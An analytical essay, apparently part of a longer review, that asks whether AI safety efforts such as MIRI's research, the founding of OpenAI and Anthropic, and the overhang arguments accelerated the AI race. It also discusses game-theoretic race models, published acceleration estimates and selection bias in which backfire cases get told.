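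In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep new results private by default. One board member recalled that MIRI had earlier checked "paranoidly" that logical induction wasn't dangerous, although the result involved no practical engineering. In *What just happened?*, Ngo attributes the new policy to MIRI's concern that its results might advance AI capabilities, and gives it as an example of people passing up prestige for their principles. But the secrecy also makes the policy hard to assess, because outsiders can't tell whether MIRI kept something dangerous from the AI companies or only hid work that was making no progress.

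Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling the programme back and looking for new approaches. In a discussion of a later MIRI fundraising appeal (2025), an employee called a research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" but said it had produced essentially nothing. The same employee thought the earlier work on agency had been a clear success because many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss the subject.

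In January 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its top priorities. Yudkowsky and Soares then wrote a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and MIRI now argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Dai had suggested in 2004 that MIRI might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI than by trying to build safe AI.

### Did the plan fail gracefully?

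Ngo begins his August 2026 history of the field by praising the intellectual clarity of the early community around MIRI. Dai objected in a comment that this community had planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team and possibly just one philosopher. Ngo had written that Karnofsky was misled about AGI for eight years, and Dai complained that Ngo left out MIRI's plan, which had lasted about as long. Dai added that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding an attempt at this plan.

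Ngo replied that MIRI had at least chosen a plan that "failed gracefully". Its first step was to understand agency, rather than to spend a lot of money and computing power on systems nobody understood. MIRI would not build anything if that step failed, and if it succeeded, MIRI would understand its situation much better and could reconsider the rest of the plan.

Ngo also asked for evidence that in 2016 MIRI still meant to build an AI. Dai pointed to MIRI's plan from about 2013 and said he did not remember MIRI clearly retracting it until much later. He also recalled that Jessica Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017, had told him some time after 2016 that MIRI was recruiting people for a serious push towards AGI. He acknowledged that by then MIRI was shifting its target from an AI that would look after humanity's whole future to a more limited one that would perform a "pivotal act",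 a single intervention big enough to end the danger.

Oliver Habryka, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, remembers their aims differently. In the discussion of Dai's 2025 post, he wrote that they had mainly wanted to solve alignment, build a research field and help important decision-makers think more clearly, though he knew much less about the years of private research. Taylor's own comments in that discussion are more cautious than Dai's summary of what she told him. She recalled people at MIRI discussing pivotal acts such as melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI, but said it was unclear how far MIRI meant to carry one out itself.

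MIRI's public documents support Habryka more than Dai. In 2017 MIRI wrote about sharing insights with developers, and in 2018 Soares hoped to pass on its understanding "to those who will need it" before they built AGI. But these statements were for donors and possible recruits, and neither ruled out MIRI building something itself. Ngo later moved some way towards Dai's view. Citing Dai's comment, he writes in the second part of his history that, as he understands it, MIRI had used doubts about aligning ordinary machine learning systems to justify trying to build AGI itself.

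Ngo's point about graceful failure holds whichever account is right. MIRI worked on theory, found that its main approach was not working, said so publicly and changed course. OpenAI's founders also changed their minds about much, but by then they had created a company that would continue without them. Another commenter similarly wrote that MIRI's attempt to solve alignment had not made the world significantly worse, but that some writers the commenter admired thought Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI had.

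Dai gave his strongest answer in the 2025 discussion. He thought it was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas had fallen so far short, because MIRI might well have destroyed the world if they had almost worked. A plan that starts with theory is safe as long as the theory plainly fails, but it becomes dangerous if researchers believe they have succeeded and have overlooked something. Dai had worried about this case all along.

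MIRI also learned less from the research about the coming race than it might have hoped. In a comment on Ngo's history, one early contributor to the theory of agency said the field had little connection with aligning the AIs companies now build, and was "only" an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy. Ngo disagrees and thinks the field may still help align them.

### A model of an AI race

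Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute used game theory to study how much safety competing teams would give up to win the race in the technical report *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is equally likely to be anything from zero to a fixed maximum. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus s finishes first. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

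A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. When e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

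Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each knows that their skill levels are 1.5 and 1.2. The weaker team gets nothing if it loses, so it is willing to drop every precaution, which gives it a score of 1.2. To stay ahead, the stronger team must keep its safety level to about 0.3, the size of its lead in skill. It wins, with a 70 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.8, the chance would have been 20 percent.

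Knowing more about the teams' skill can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose the maximum skill is 2 and neither team knows its own skill or its rival's. Each team does best to take every precaution, because cutting safety would make winning less valuable and only slightly more likely, so the risk is zero. If each team learns only its own skill, weak teams start to cut safety, and the average risk rises to 33 percent. If both teams' skill levels become public, it rises to about 42 percent, because teams with similar skill now know that they are close.

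More teams can also raise the risk. When nobody knows any skill levels, going from two teams to four raises the risk from zero to 50 percent. This is because each team is less likely to win and loses less by making its own victory more dangerous.

Neither result holds in every case. If the maximum skill is 1 instead of 2, learning one's own skill still raises the average risk, from 50 to 67 percent, but also learning the rival's skill doesn't raise it further. Extra teams can lower the risk slightly when each team knows only its own skill and hardly minds losing, because the winner is then likely to be more skilled and can take more precautions.

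A single team has no reason to skimp on safety in this model, so adding a second can only leave the risk unchanged or increase it. Ben Hoffman made much the same objection to OpenAI in 2017. OpenAI's founders could answer that the model leaves out their main reason for acting, which was that they thought Google might be less careful than they were. In the model, all teams care equally about avoiding disaster. The model also has no governments that could impose safety rules, and it gives teams no second chance after a small mistake. Its percentages are therefore no guide to the real danger. But it shows that a race can become dangerous even when every team wants to avoid a disaster, and anyone planning to start a new lab had reason to consider that.

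### Openness and the closure of the Oxford institute

Bostrom discussed OpenAI's other founding idea, openness, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He pointed out that developers can be open about different things, including source code, scientific findings, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to be mostly good in the short term because useful technology would spread faster.

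The long-term effects of openness were harder to judge. If developers share code and scientific findings, their competitors can keep up, and the leader may have no time to use a safety method that slows development or makes its AI less capable. Openness about capabilities might have a similar effect, as in the race model. Sharing safety techniques and goals looked more beneficial, since it could make every project safer or help rivals trust one another. Bostrom also thought the value of openness might depend on whose interests count. People alive today could gain from faster progress because they might otherwise die before AI brings its benefits, while future generations would gain more from a safe transition, even if it came later.

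This is more precise than the public argument at OpenAI's launch, which treated openness largely as one policy. But Bostrom's paper came late, more than a year after the launch and long after OpenAI's founders had agreed in private not to share everything.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford's philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising funds in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. AI companies had been free to use or ignore its findings, and it no longer existed when they were spending billions of dollars on the AI race it had studied.

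### What OpenAI's founders could have read

The race model was available more than two years before OpenAI's launch, and the evidence that the founders knew of it is indirect but fairly good. Bostrom included a short account of it in *Superintelligence*. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014, and Altman praised it on his blog in February 2015, three months before he proposed the new lab to Musk. Neither recommendation proves that they read or remembered that passage. The warning Musk received in January 2016 linked to Scott Alexander's blog post on openness, not to the institute's research.

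Altman had a reason to think the model did not count against him. He assumed that somebody would build AI, so he saw a choice between Google winning and somebody else winning. To use the model, he would also have had to ask how Google would behave once it had a serious rival. He and Musk do not discuss that question in the surviving emails from before they founded OpenAI. OpenAI addressed the danger of such a race in its 2018 Charter, more than two years after the launch.

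## Would the race have come as fast without these actions?

In 2015 Sam Altman proposed a new lab on the assumption that somebody would build advanced AI whatever he did. If he was right, OpenAI mostly changed who built it; otherwise, its founders helped to cause what they feared. The other cases also raise the question of whether AI would have advanced as fast anyway. People worried about AI may have brought powerful AI closer without making it more dangerous, so anyone who calls their actions a backfire has to show both the acceleration and the harm.

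### What was already under way

Computing had been getting cheaper for decades. If its price halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $5 million today will cost $1.25 million in five years and about $300,000 in ten. Eventually, many groups can afford an experiment that only one rich lab would once have tried. A lab that declines to run it may delay the result but probably can't prevent it.

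The main technical breakthroughs also came from people with little connection to the AI risk community. AlexNet, the 2012 network built by Geoffrey Hinton and two students, ran on two graphics cards made for video games. It got about 15 percent of the pictures wrong in a leading competition, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. Google had started its deep learning group, Google Brain, in 2011, and Facebook followed in 2013 with a lab under Yann LeCun. According to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, the warnings about AI had still not convinced LeCun in 2024. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, the network design behind GPT and nearly every later language model. They were trying to improve machine translation, and anyone could use their design.

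Chatbots were also on the way before ChatGPT. Google announced one called LaMDA in 2021 but did not release it. Two Google researchers who had worked on it left to found Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public two months before ChatGPT. In a comment on *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo counts only three ChatGPT-like systems in 2022, all built with the help of AI safety people. That count looks too low given LaMDA and Character.AI, but neither started a rush of investment.

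### Where progress depended on a few people

Far fewer people believed that a simple network would keep improving if a lab spent much more on computing. According to *What just happened?*, Dario Amodei argued for this around 2018 in a long document he never published. In 2019 Jan Leike told DeepMind's safety team, on similar grounds, that AGI was about six years away. Ngo remembers Shane Legg as almost the only other person at DeepMind who was sympathetic. Legg's AGI team was then building a huge virtual world called Gaia, where AI agents were supposed to learn by doing things like hunting and eating each other.

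Google had invented the transformer but at first chose not to scale up language models aggressively, as Paul Christiano notes in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. DeepMind started its first large language model in 2020, after Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI. Several companies had the chips, network design and text they needed, but OpenAI was unusual in betting so heavily on combining them. This is the best evidence that particular people affected the timing.

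It is harder to tell whether the rush of investment after ChatGPT would have come as fast without it. *What just happened?* cites estimates that AI investment made up 39 percent of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas. ChatGPT clearly helped to start the rush. But language model start-ups were already raising money at billion-dollar valuations by early 2023, and investors would not have kept spending if later models had been useless. A similar product from Google a year or two later might have had much the same effect.

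### Was OpenAI's path inevitable?

The journalist Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* that everything OpenAI did was "the opposite of inevitable" (quoted by Ngo in *What just happened?*). She argues that only OpenAI combined billionaire founders, an unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money, and that the enormous cost of today's models and the race to build them could not have come from anywhere else. She also thinks the belief that AGI was coming anyway served OpenAI as an excuse, because the company could justify each more powerful model as preparation for it.

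Ngo replies that language models could have come from elsewhere, and that Hao underrates Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing. This is a good answer to her strongest claim. But cheaper computing does not determine when a company will risk billions of dollars on an unproven idea, and Hao's evidence about Altman and his backers is still relevant to that narrower question.

*On Inevitability* (2026), an essay arguing that superintelligence is not inevitable, makes a similar distinction. Something may be almost certain to happen within a million years and still be avoidable within ten. The essay argues that an inevitable technology would not depend on so few people. By its count, there are in effect two frontier companies, both in one city, and each small advance costs them hundreds of billions of dollars. A small group of researchers keeps moving between the leading labs. The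 spread of nuclear weapons once looked more inevitable than this, when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them, but none of them built any.

The count of two leaves out Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, which all nearly matched leading American models at some point in 2024 or 2025. But a follower knows the method works, can hire people who have used it, and can point investors to a product that has already succeeded. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI showed its first reasoning model. These followers are strong evidence that no single company could have stopped the race by 2025, but weak evidence about what would have happened if nobody had scaled up GPT-2 in 2019.

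### Estimates in weeks, months and years

Few people have published a number for the acceleration, and most of those who did were writing comments online. The most careful attempt is the exchange under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, in which Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release sped up the race by one to four weeks, and Oliver Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Habryka defended his figure of $10 billion in extra investment by guessing that AI investment varied by about half from year to year, and that new products accounted for about half of that variation. New products would then account for a quarter of his total for AI investment, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT was by far the biggest product, so he thought it reasonable to credit it with 8 to 20 percent of that amount.

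Christiano thought an increase of this size would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only one year. Habryka's estimate was higher, partly because he counted the extra money three to five times as heavily, assuming it would go more directly into AGI research than most AI investment does. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

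Another commenter thought Habryka's total was much too high, because a company investing $50 billion a year could hire about 55,000 people, and the big technology companies had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees each. The commenter guessed $50 billion for all the major companies together. Ten billion dollars would be a fifth of that, so either Habryka gave ChatGPT too much credit or its effect was larger than Christiano had accepted. Christiano thought he and Habryka differed more generally, because he tends to put more weight on fundamentals and Habryka on chance.

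In a separate online discussion in 2023, a critic of Anthropic guessed that the company's existence had brought advanced AI three to five months closer. The critic based this mainly on the belief that Anthropic had caused OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier, and expected the effect to grow because early products attract money and talent. Someone replied that releasing a product some months early does not bring the most powerful AI forward by as much, because research would have continued in the meantime. They added that a later release would also have delayed politicians' attention.

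The largest estimate comes from a commenter on *What just happened?*, who thought the whole AI safety community had brought AI forward by 24 to 48 months at most. The commenter argued that unrelated organisations had been scaling up their models since as early as 2012, but gave no calculation for the estimate.

All these numbers are guesses, but they contradict each other less than they seem to because they cover different things, from one product release to one company to everything a community did over more than a decade. They could all be roughly right if most single actions sped AI up by weeks or months, and all of them together sped it up by a year or more.

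### When everyone expects someone else to act

Adding up the effects of individual actions can give a badly wrong total. Imagine that three companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each have a chatbot ready in January 2023 but worry that releasing it would start a race. A fourth company has no such worry, but its chatbot will not be ready until January 2025.

Ash expects Birch and Cedar to release theirs, so it sees nothing to gain by waiting. Birch and Cedar reason the same way, and all three go ahead. Each can truthfully say that it did not speed up the race, because the other two would have started it on the same day. Their separate effects therefore add up to zero, even though together they started the race two years early.

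Each company predicted the others correctly, but only because they all acted on the same prediction. If they could have trusted each other to wait, each might have preferred to wait. But if the fourth company's chatbot were going to be ready in February 2023, waiting would gain only a month, and "someone else will do it" would be a fairly good defence.

The strength of the defence therefore depends on how far behind the nearest unworried developer was. LaMDA and Character.AI suggest that the gap was short for ChatGPT. It was probably longer for GPT-2 and GPT-3, because so few people outside OpenAI believed in scaling.

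In *What just happened?*, Ngo compares people who rely on this defence to investors who plan to profit from a bubble and sell just before it bursts. Both have to predict the decisions of others who are trying to predict theirs. He suggests that people should choose as if they were deciding for a much wider group. A commenter pointed out that this rule can also favour joining the labs, because a world in which every careful person stayed away might be worse. The rule shows that the excuse is circular, but people who follow it still have to judge whether the world would be safer if careful people joined the labs or stayed away.

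### Would a later start have ended in a sudden jump?

Even if these people did bring AI closer, they may have made its arrival safer. The main argument for this is about overhangs: unused potential for AI progress, such as idle computing power, that developers could later use up in a sudden jump. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson discussed the possibility in 2008. According to *What just happened?*, people later began to use it as a reason to make progress quickly. Christiano compared low investment in language models to "dry tinder". He also thought it would be significantly better for training a transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since developers already spending $10 billion cannot easily multiply their spending again.

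A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose a dangerous AI needs 1,000 units of computing power, and the world's chips can supply 1 unit in 2020, with the supply growing tenfold every three years. If companies use all of it from the start, they reach 1,000 units in 2029, after nine years of working with gradually stronger systems. If they ignore AI until 2028, about 460 units are already available when they start. They still reach 1,000 in 2029, but with only a year to learn from real systems. In this example, starting early gives people eight more years of practice without bringing the danger closer.

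Ngo objects that progress compounds. Early success attracts money, which pays for more chips, and better AI helps people build the next AI. Suppose an early start makes computing power grow tenfold every two years instead of every three. Companies then reach 1,000 units in 2026, three years sooner. They still have six years of practice, but the last tenfold increase, from 100 units to 1,000, takes two years instead of three. If spending grows fastest near the end, that increase could take less than the single year a late start would have allowed.

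One commenter on *What just happened?* fears that something like this is happening. The commenter expects investment in chips to rise most steeply over the next two or three years, around when AI may begin to improve itself rapidly. If that's right, people tried to use up the overhang at almost the worst possible time.

Ngo also objects to the way people used the argument. Some wanted to speed up algorithms, others investment or public understanding, and each group assumed that something else would limit progress later. That assumption fails if people speed up every input. Ngo recalls Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce a possible overhang of computing power. He later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply of computing power.

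Several safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improving AI software cause runaway progress without any more chips. Ngo does not expect this, but thinks that if it happens, work meant to reduce the hardware overhang will have made it come sooner. A defender of the argument replied that everyone had always agreed about that, and that the intended benefit was a slower singularity, which having fewer chips would still provide. The reply is logically sound, but it helps only if the singularity comes while chips are scarcer than they would otherwise have been, and the investment boom has been increasing the supply.

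Critics also doubt that a later start would have been so abrupt. A commenter who used to find the overhang argument extremely convincing now thinks that delaying the language model boom by four years would not have made it much faster. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a four-year delay lets developers buy about three times as much for the same money, which is a real increase but far smaller than the one in the example.

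Another commenter argued that companies will work on visible faults whenever they appear. If powerful AI came later, people would have about as long to study those faults, and researchers would have extra years to work on problems that are harder to notice. A defender of the overhang argument would answer that a late start leaves less time once the faults appear.

The argument is strongest for early work with small models, when computing was cheap and few companies were investing. It is a weak defence of ChatGPT's release or anything else that greatly increased investment, because that investment also increases the supply of chips.

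### Were early language models better for safety?

Another defence is the view, shared by Christiano and Sam Marks, that language models are a safer route to AGI than the likely alternatives. Without the early push for them, DeepMind might have put much more effort into agents trained in virtual worlds like Gaia.

Ngo answers in *What just happened?* that language models also seem to have been a crucial bottleneck, so anyone who sped them up sped up AI as a whole. The two routes have also become more similar. *On Inevitability* notes that the leading companies have recently concentrated on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that made the other route look dangerous. This may reduce the advantage of the language-model route, though a system that starts from human writing could still be easier to understand than one never trained on it. The argument is reasonable but has little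 direct evidence, because nobody can observe a world in which DeepMind's original approach came first.

### The cases compared

The ratings below are judgements about the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. "Harm" means a higher risk from AI than there would otherwise have been.

| Case | Evidence of acceleration | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Backing DeepMind | Moderate. Few investors took AGI seriously in 2010, but Google Brain grew up separately. | Weak to moderate. DeepMind's sale to Google helped prompt the founding of OpenAI. |
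| Founding OpenAI | Strong. It scaled up language models before most others believed in them, then released ChatGPT. | Moderate. It gave DeepMind a serious rival, but early language models may have been a safer route. |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | Weak. Other donors or investors might have supplied the money. | Weak. The grant lent OpenAI respectability but also bought some oversight. |
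| RLHF research | Moderate. Informed guesses range from days to about two months. | Weak. It helped to sell AI products but also made them behave better. |
| Founding Anthropic | Moderate. It added a strong competitor, but the race had other causes. | Weak to moderate. Rivals felt more pressure but also adopted similar safety rules. |
| *Situational Awareness* | Weak for policy, and weak to moderate for the fund's investments. | Weak. Officials already worried about China, and the chip investment may fail. |
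| MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute | Very weak for their research, moderate for their warnings, which helped inspire founders of AI labs. | Weak. The same warnings helped create the field of alignment. |

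## Which cases get told and which are forgotten

To measure how often attempts to reduce AI risk backfire, we would need to count all the attempts, including the ones nobody talks about. A list of famous cases cannot show this, even if every case on it did some harm, because people notice or retell some cases more readily than others. This selection effect probably makes backfires look more common than they are, though some backfires also stay hidden.

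### Who tells the story

Critics with different aims use nearly the same examples. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the people who warn about AGI have done more than anyone to speed it up, and that without them there might be no race. Torres cites DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which Elon Musk announced four months after signing a letter that called for a pause. Torres is hostile to the movements behind the warnings and wants governments to stop listening to them.

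Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics at the research firm Bismarck Analysis, published *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* in January 2025. He calls the movement's record at steering AI "abysmal" and compares it to that of environmentalists who opposed nuclear power and got coal plants instead. But he sees no good reason to think superintelligence is near, and he considers the labs' work the greatest AI breakthroughs of his lifetime. He complains that the movement achieved the opposite of what it wanted, which is different from saying that it made the world more dangerous. From this record, he predicts that if the same people persuade the US government that AI is all-important, it will fund military AI research.

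Nearly all of Landau-Taylor's examples concern the labs: who funded them, who founded them, how effective altruists let the labs recruit at their conferences from 2015, and how the attempt to remove Sam Altman failed. A commenter on the essay blamed much of the record on poor decisions and incompetence among AI safety leaders, and called the attempt to oust Altman "terribly executed". Each example may be accurate, but Landau-Taylor chose them to show that a strategy had failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often such strategies fail.

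Richard Ngo writes as a former insider who regrets some of what he did at the labs and hopes to persuade a few researchers to become independent of the existing field. Defenders of the labs are no more neutral, since Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano were all defending decisions they had helped make.

### How a case becomes famous

A new AI company usually has to succeed before it can speed up AI much. Suppose ten groups of people worried about AI risk start labs, nine run out of money within two years, and the tenth builds a product that sets off a race. Journalists will write books about the tenth. The other nine did little harm and perhaps a little good, but anyone who later looks at "labs founded for safety" will find only the one that backfired.

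Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the decision behind it. Denrell, a management researcher, observed in an interview with Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2004) that people call much the same behaviour visionary when it works and reckless when it fails. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), 692 people rated medical decisions after reading how they had turned out. People rated the same decision much worse when the outcome was bad, by roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count showed the effect, though the estimate for them is less precise.

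The evidence is weaker for a related bias, in which people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported this in a 1975 experiment. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists three attempts to repeat the experiment. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect, and the other two failed.

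The case against the labs does not rest entirely on hindsight, because some critics wrote down their objections in advance. Scott Alexander published his within a week of OpenAI's launch, and Ben Hoffman did so in 2017. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI, why a campaign about the dangers of AGI wouldn't inspire people to build it. He says both knew the argument and thought it quite possible that they would make things worse, but neither explained why the benefits would be greater. He published this recollection twelve years later, and he admits that he had imagined a contest with foreign powers, while the actual race was between American companies seeking profit.

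People also remember warnings selectively. Alexander and Hoffman still get reread because much of what the two feared came about. To judge how foreseeable the backfires were, one would also need the warnings from those years that turned out to be wrong.

### Restraint that nobody sees

People rarely leave a record of what they decide not to do. A researcher from ACS, a group in Prague that studies the alignment of complex systems, gave an example in a comment on *What just happened?*. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed why language models were bad at long tasks and what would help. One idea was to give a model space to write out its thoughts, as a person uses a whiteboard. Another was to build a "harness", software around the model that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. Developers later used both ideas to make AI much more capable.

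The group thought these were easy ways to advance capabilities, so it did not write them up and went back to theory. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken," the researcher wrote. If ACS had pursued the ideas, it might have become larger, richer and better known. In fact, it had trouble keeping staff and raising money from 2023 to 2025, though its funding has grown since 2026.

It is hard to say how much good ACS did by keeping quiet. Google researchers had published in 2022 on getting models to reason step by step, and another commenter pointed out that having an idea is a small part of making it succeed. If the ideas were about to spread anyway, ACS delayed them very little. Labs defend themselves with the same argument when they say that someone else would have done what they did. Anyone who rejects that argument for OpenAI should be willing to give ACS some credit.

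Withholding an idea is also hard to prove because, as one person replied, anyone can claim not to have done something. Someone else suggested publishing a hash of each withheld idea, a short code computed from a text that can later prove the text existed without revealing it beforehand. A third person had considered this but gave up because showing that an idea was any good would have taken a lot of writing and perhaps experiments.

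The best-known cases of restraint come from organisations that were already prominent. MIRI announced that it would keep its research private, and Anthropic said publicly that it had held back Claude. Ngo describes a less familiar case. As he understands it, Janus, an independent researcher, knew how to get models to reason step by step more than a year before the method became common, but did not publicise it for fear of speeding up AI.

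Fame also affects whom people admire for their integrity. The ACS researcher mentioned Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, left over its approach to safety and then warned the public. People listened partly because he had worked there. A more far-sighted Kokotajlo might never have joined, and few would have heard of him. Ngo saw some truth in this and named Hoffman as someone who had seen the problem early but received little attention for it.

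### The arithmetic

Let p be the share of all actions that backfire, b the probability that a backfire becomes widely known, and n the probability that any other action does. The share of backfires among the known cases is then:

pb / (pb + (1 − p)n)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 actions backfire, so the backfire rate p is 0.1. If people hear about 90% of the backfires (b = 0.9) and 10% of the other actions (n = 0.1), they hear about 90 of each. Half of the cases they know about are then backfires, five times the true share.

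The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose half of the known cases backfired. If backfires are as likely as other actions to become known, the true share is also half. If they are three times as likely to become known, the true share is 25 percent, and if they are nine times as likely, it is 10 percent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the ratio of b to n, which nobody has measured.

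People could even be less likely to hear about backfires than about other actions. Funders like to announce successes, board members sign confidentiality agreements, and someone who hears a warning about AI may quietly take a job building it. If people heard about only 20 percent of backfires but 40 percent of other actions, and 10 percent of all actions backfired, backfires would make up about 5 percent of the cases people heard about. People surely hear about nearly all backfires involving companies as large as OpenAI, but they may hear about almost none of the small grants that went wrong.

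### A fairer sample

The remedy is to choose cases by a rule before looking at how they turned out. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, did this on a small scale for a fund that supports work on AI risk and other threats to humanity's future. He took all the grants the fund had made in two rounds at least two years earlier, set aside five because of a conflict of interest, and looked for public traces of the other 23.

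Eleven of the grants had done as well as expected or better, and six had fallen short. Sempere found very little information about the other six, which had received 36 percent of the money. When he followed up on some of the obscure grants, he learned that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He kept most of his individual verdicts private, partly because a bad public review might hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk. Keeping verdicts private is also one way that failures disappear from the record. He measured success against expectations, so he had no category for a grant that made matters worse.

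A reasonable rule for choosing cases across the field would be to include every major organisation, grant or campaign on AI risk from 2010 to 2024 that appears in a public timeline. *Timeline of AI safety* aims to list the launch of every AI safety organisation and most of Open Philanthropy's grants in the area. Its yearly highlights for 2013 to 2023 name roughly 40 organisations, grants and campaigns. Of these, only OpenAI and Anthropic became frontier labs, and adding DeepMind, founded in 2010, would make three. Most of the rest are research centres, funds, conferences and forums that Torres and Landau-Taylor never mention.

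This list is still selective, since a group that folded before anyone noticed it won't be on it. But the compilers did not use backfiring as a criterion for choosing entries.

The ratings below cover ten entries from the highlights and two later California bills. "Helpful" means the action probably made the risk from AI lower than it would otherwise have been. These are mostly large, well-documented cases, so the tally is not an estimate of p.

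| Action | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute and its first conference, 2014–15 | Unclear | It funded safety research, but the conference also helped to inspire OpenAI. |
| Founding of OpenAI, 2015 | Harmful | It gave DeepMind a serious rival, though early language models may have been a safer route. |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, 2017 | Unclear | It bought some oversight and lent OpenAI respectability. |
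| Founding of Anthropic, 2021 | Unclear | It put pressure on rivals, which also adopted similar safety rules. |
| Alignment Research Center, 2021 | Helpful | Its testing group helped to develop the ideas behind company safety policies. |
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | Unclear | It funded safety projects, then collapsed and left their future uncertain. |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Unclear | No leading lab paused, but more people began to call for restraint. |
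| Company safety policies, 2023 | Helpful | They committed companies to test for dangerous abilities, though the rules are weak. |
| Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | Helpful | It got China and the United States to sign a joint declaration, but set no binding limits. |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2023 | Helpful | It gave a government its own experts on advanced AI. |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Unclear | The governor vetoed it, but it may have prepared the way for a weaker law. |
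| California's SB 53, 2025 | Helpful | It turned some voluntary promises into legal duties. |

The UK AI Security Institute is one of the easier cases to rate. It began in 2023 as a government taskforce and does not sell AI, so it has little reason to hurry. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a review of the field, reports that most government institutes of this kind still exist and that many have grown. Their survival and growth don't prove that they have prevented any harm. The rating depends more on how hard it is to see such an institute greatly raising the risk, unless its approval makes people trust a dangerous model.

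The Bletchley summit, held in Britain the same year, also led to a series of expert reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) had outside reviewers from groups as varied as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the African Centre for Technology Studies. A shared account of the evidence should make agreement between governments a little easier, though it does not oblige anyone to act.

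The pause letter is harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The labs did not pause, and Musk's new company shows that people who signed the letter were not necessarily committed to a pause. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, many other groups called for a pause after the letter, and governments became more involved that year. But ChatGPT had come out only months before the letter, so officials would probably have paid more attention to AI anyway.

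*Have we already lost?* objects that many company safety policies never mention withdrawing a model from use, that xAI may already have broken its policy, and that Anthropic has loosened its own.

The policies are probably still helpful, because even a weak written policy gives employees, journalists and lawmakers something to hold a company to.

Two California bills show why a failed campaign is hard to classify. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It had broad public support but was controversial in the technology industry, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. SB 1047 may have made SB 53 possible, but it may also have prompted the industry to organise against regulation.

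Even helpful actions may be much too small. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025 and is well behind. He now hopes at best to remove 80 percent of the risk with 20 percent of the effort that slower progress would have allowed.

### One chain of companies

OpenAI grew partly out of DeepMind, and Anthropic partly out of OpenAI, so the three companies are not separate tests of the idea that people worried about AI should build it themselves. Researchers also moved between them and took their arguments with them. Jan Leike, for example, has worked at all three. Ngo complains that Amodei, by racing on behalf of OpenAI, helped create the problem he now says Anthropic must solve.

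Several backfires are weaker evidence if one caused the others than if they were independent. Suppose one person thinks that safety-minded labs backfire 60 percent of the time, and another thinks 30 percent. A single backfire is twice as likely if the first estimate is right. Three independent backfires would be eight times as likely, which is strong evidence for the higher estimate. But if the first backfire largely caused the other two, the three together are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

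Anthropic's founders had seen what happened at OpenAI and could have gone into government or academic research instead of starting a lab, so their case is some evidence about whether people learn from experience. It is much weaker evidence about how often a new lab would backfire if it started in different circumstances.

### When one failure outweighs the successes

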